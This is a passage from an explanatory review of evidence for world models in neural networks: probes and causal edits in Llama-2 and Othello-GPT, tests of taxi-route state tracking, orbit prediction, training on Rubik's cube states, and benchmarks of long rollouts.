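Negative values again mean that the probe did worse than guessing the average. Probes trained on four continents did not work on the fifth, as they should have if the model represented latitude along one direction for the whole world. This is strong evidence against a single linear map of the world. Probes for dates did slightly better. On historical periods missing from the probe's training data, a probe on Llama-2 explained 19% of the variance in the year of death, while one on the static word vectors explained none.

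The low correlations within countries are partly due to how the probe is trained. It minimises total error, and nearly all the variance lies between countries, so fitting the order of towns within France would reduce that error very little. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear map could predict from the country, a new probe ordered places within countries with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing everything that static word vectors could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains some local geography that these word vectors lack. Barenholtz did not test a larger language model, and Llama-2 dates from 2023, so current models may do better.

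The same control weakens some newer results. In 2026, for example, researchers used the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify fictional characters' emotions, even when the text never named those emotions. Barenholtz applied static word vectors to similar stories about 12 emotions. In comparisons between a story with a particular emotion and one without it, the vectors ranked the story with the emotion higher 84% to 88% of the time. The original stories were not public, so this comparison is less direct than the one for places.

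### How the calendar gets into word counts

Barenholtz presents word associations as an alternative to a model of the world. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why the two can go together. They start from the ratio

P_ij / (P_i P_j),

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of the individual words. The best InfoNCE score measures the same kind of ratio. For the names of months, the ratio depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are in the year. January and February co-occur about as often as November and December do.

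Simple word-vector models learn the main patterns in a table of such ratios. If each entry depends only on the distance around a circle, those patterns are waves, and the vector for a month at angle θ on the calendar is

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …).

The first two coordinates place the months on a circle. When co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, as it roughly does in real text, the later waves are smaller. If the typical fall-off distance is half a circle, the second pair of coordinates has about 27% of the variance of the first pair. Years lie on a line instead of a circle, but their vectors also consist of waves. A weighted sum of these waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can read the year. Each shorter wave makes the reading more precise.

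The predicted shapes matched both word vectors and the internal representations of large language models. In word vectors, the shapes remained even after removing every sentence that mentions two months. Karkada and colleagues show that this is because the time of year affects how often many other words occur, such as "snow", so the order of the months can be recovered from those words alone. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, the co-occurrence of chords hardly changes when all the notes move up or down together, and the theory closely predicts the resulting circle of chord vectors.

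In this account, a latent variable shapes the representation through word counts, much as premise 2 of the general argument requires. The co-occurrence objection still limits how much credit the network deserves, because a simple method can extract the calendar from the same counts. But the objection doesn't show that the circle of months is unrelated to the actual year.

### Editing the board

A probe can find a variable that the network never uses, so the causal condition requires that editing the variable in the representation changes the output to match. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) notes that the edit must also change the intended information without damaging the rest.

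Li, Hopkins and colleagues took a partly played game of Othello, chose one square and adjusted the network's activations until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They repeated the edit at every later layer, because those layers also receive information from before the edit. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

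Editing reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, so the edited network made about one wrong prediction in 17 cases. Edits to boards that no legal game can reach worked even better, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This is impressive because the network cannot have learned its response to such boards from examples.

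Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's internal board simply by adding a vector at each layer in the direction that the linear probe had found. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. This simplicity matters because Sutter and colleagues showed that a causal test means little without a limit on how complex the map from the network's activations to the proposed variables can be. Othello-GPT thus has a world model that a probe can read and that affects the moves it predicts.

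Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to language models in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They probed the models' representations for the positions of objects in artificial descriptions, then edited those representations. They reported evidence that the models both encode the positions linearly and use them.

Probes can detect other variables in a network's activations, but editing those activations rarely changes the output to match. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers gave language models the first sentence of a story and used a small nonlinear probe to predict which animal the model would name in the second. For two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, the probe scored nearly 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that point in the text with those from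 a different story. In every model they tested, this changed the animal to the one from the other story in fewer than 10% of cases.

The result is a reason to be cautious about probes, but it doesn't prove that the models had no plan. A model could still use attention to recover the original animal from the rest of the first sentence. A failed edit is therefore weaker evidence against a causal variable than a successful, selective edit is for one.

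### A board built from rules of thumb

The edits don't show how Othello-GPT computes the board or whether it always relies on it. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the 30th move, halfway through the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end, when a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves and a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the board still changed the predictions in the endgame, with an average of only 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use the board alongside other methods.

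*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from July 2024, examines these methods in more detail and describes many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule applies when a player has played on A4 and squares B4 and C4 are both occupied. It pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", even when B4 or C4 is actually "mine". Later layers then have to correct the mistake.

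Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. In three of the network's eight layers, neurons tied to a single move detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in the later layers, except the last, lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. Switching them off in the last layer raised the matching move's probability by 15 points. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in a game.

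These findings undermine the idea that the network learned Othello as a short set of general rules, but not the claim that it has a world model in the state sense, because that claim leaves open how the network computes the board. One reader of the report pointed out that an ordinary program also looks like a long list of local checks if you watch the processor run it. The network's design also rules out the obvious method of updating the board move by move, which can take up to 60 sequential steps, because Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Many rules working in parallel may be close to the best solution available to it.

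### Different routes to the same corner

Researchers can also test state tracking without access to a network's activations. If two taxi routes end at the same corner, any drive that is possible after one is possible after the other. In the theory of formal languages, two sequences lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations, so researchers can compare the continuations the network allows after each sequence.

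In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes of taxi journeys in New York. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, but the street map implied by their routes was incoherent. The networks did badly on a compression test, which checks whether a network accepts the same continuations after two different routes to the same place. They did worst at intersections with many two-way streets.

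Predicting legal turns is weak evidence that a network has learned a city's map. In a city with two-way streets and a grid of 100 by 100 corners, a driver can go in any of four directions at 9,604 of the 10,000 corners, which are all those not on the edge. A network that always allowed all four directions would therefore be exactly right at 96% of corners without any information about its location. The results also depended on how far ahead the researchers looked. One network trained on random walks scored 100% for compression when they compared only the next turn, but 50% when they also compared longer continuations.

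In the same tests, a network trained on random Othello games recovered the true state, but one trained on championship games did not. Probes also made over five times as many errors on the championship version. Strong players avoid most possible boards, so their games contain fewer cases where different openings lead to the same position. This may explain the difference, but the championship data set was also far smaller, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

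A network can score poorly on compression and still represent its position. Its activations might contain both the correct corner and a record of the last few turns, and its output head might use both. A linear probe could then find the corner, even though the network would still accept different continuations after different routes to it. The taxi results are evidence that the network lacks a causally complete world model and fails the behavioural standard that Mullainathan and Vafa favour. They are less decisive about what a probe might find.

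The difference matters most when a journey departs from the usual routes. Vafa and colleagues tested this with detours, replacing the network's proposed turn with another legal one. A driver who knows the map can plan a new route from there, but a network that has only learned common sequences of turns may get lost.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A network that organises its inputs by state should generalise by state. Suppose researchers briefly train Othello-GPT on 100 positions to predict whether the player about to move has more discs. The retrained network should give the same answer for any two games that have reached the same board. If its answers also tend to agree for different boards with the same legal moves, it is probably grouping boards by legal moves instead.

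Vafa, Mullainathan and others introduced the inductive-bias probe in 2025. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many. To probe it, the researchers train the network on a small amount of data from a new task. The network's answers to other inputs then show which inputs it treats as alike.

They applied the method to a transformer trained on the orbits of planets. The network predicted trajectories well. According to Newton, the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

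F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. But when the researchers retrained the network to predict forces, its answers did not follow this law.

Good predictions of an orbit do not require a force. Take a planet on a circular orbit, with 100 observations per revolution, and let x₃ be its latest position and x₁ and x₂ the two before it. The formula

x₄ ≈ 3x₃ − 3x₂ + x₁

predicts the next position with an error of about 0.025% of the orbit's radius. It assumes only that the planet moves smoothly, and it would work about as well for a toy train on a circular track.

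The experiment undermines the claim that accurate prediction leads a network to the laws behind its data. Premise 5, that a good representation serves new tasks, also clearly fails here. The experiment is weaker evidence about world models in the state sense. Force is a nonlinear function of distance, so a network could represent every position linearly and still not arrive at an inverse-square law from a few examples. The outcome may also depend on how the network is retrained. A linear probe for position on the same network would be useful, because the two results together could distinguish a missing state from a missing law.

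### Teaching the state directly

When next-token prediction gives a poor representation of the state, an obvious remedy is to train the network on the state itself. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tried this with a 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. The cube has 24 coloured squares and about 3.67 million possible states, none more than 11 moves from the solution. The network received a scrambled cube and had to produce the moves of a shortest solution. The data did not include the state of the cube after each move, so the network had to infer it.

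They compared three kinds of training:

- The first used only next-move prediction.
- The second began with random moves, after which the network had to report the colour of every square, and then switched to next-move prediction.
- The third combined both tasks from the start.

Linear probes recover the state of the cube more accurately from the networks trained to output it. This is almost inevitable for combined training, because the network outputs colours through a linear head and the loss therefore already rewards what a linear probe measures. In Li and colleagues' terms, such a world model isn't emergent. The networks that learned the colours first are more informative, because they kept their advantage after the researchers removed that head and trained them on moves alone.

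In a stricter test, the researchers edited the representation in 36,440 cases, replacing the colours of the current cube with those of another cube. The two cubes were equally far from their solutions but had no good next move in common. The networks trained on the state switched more often to a move that suited the new cube, which suggests that their predictions depended more on their representation of the cube.

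Finally, Gupta and colleagues trained the networks further with reinforcement learning. Each network tried several solutions for a cube and received a reward of 1 for each that worked and 0 for the others. Networks with better representations of the cube's state gained more from this stage, especially on cubes far from the solution. Learning the colours first worked better than learning both tasks together.

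This supports premise 5 more directly than most evidence, because the researchers varied the representation and measured the effect on later learning. However, the networks that learned the colours first also had an extra stage of training on extra data, which could explain part of their advantage. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as work in progress, with one kind of network and one task. The study shows that direct training on the state produces a better world model than next-move prediction does, but not that next-move prediction fails to produce one.

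### Ninety steps ahead

All of these tests except the one on orbits concern the state sense. The natural test for the dynamics sense is to run a model on its own predictions and see how long it stays accurate. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave four kinds of model ten steps of a simulated world and the actions for the next 90, then measured the error of the predicted states. The worlds were simple and fully visible, with no rewards and no randomness in the physical tasks.

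| Task | Recurrent network (RSSM) | Transformer | Diffusion Forcing | MoSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spinning object | 341.6 | 64.08 | 2.32 | 0.632 |
| circular motion | 0.823 | 0.978 | 0.018 | 0.0012 |
| points in a moving camera's view | 4.67 | 1.669 | 0.148 | 0.091 |
| Pong, a video game | 1,094.9 | 545.74 | 332.79 | 2,683.9 |

Each entry is a mean squared error, and the units differ between tasks, so only numbers in the same row can be compared. Diffusion Forcing starts from noise and refines a whole sequence of states. MoSim learns how fast the state changes, as in a physical equation of motion. It did extremely well on the physical tasks but worse than every other model on Pong, where the state can change abruptly.

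MoSim succeeds partly because its designers specify which inputs are positions and which are velocities. Its errors also grew exponentially over longer periods. Even an error that grows by only 5% at every step is about 81 times as large after 90 steps. The results therefore support a world model in the dynamics sense only for a limited time and a limited class of worlds. They do not test for a world model in the state sense, because the models received positions and velocities as numbers and did not have to infer them from pixels.

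*RolloutFaith* (2026) points out that earlier tests of visual world models did not edit an internal representation once and then follow the effect through the model's later predictions. Those tests could therefore miss a model that responds correctly to an edited position at the next step but returns to the old position ten steps later.

Current language models have a related weakness. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests how well they forecast quantities, infer hidden traits and predict the effects of interventions in simulated worlds with many interacting agents. GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model, was the best at forecasting but did worse than chance at inferring traits. Most models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance, but nearly all estimated its size less accurately than if they had assumed no effect. Even when their final answers were right, models often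 got intermediate states wrong, and those with more accurate intermediate states tended to predict interventions better.
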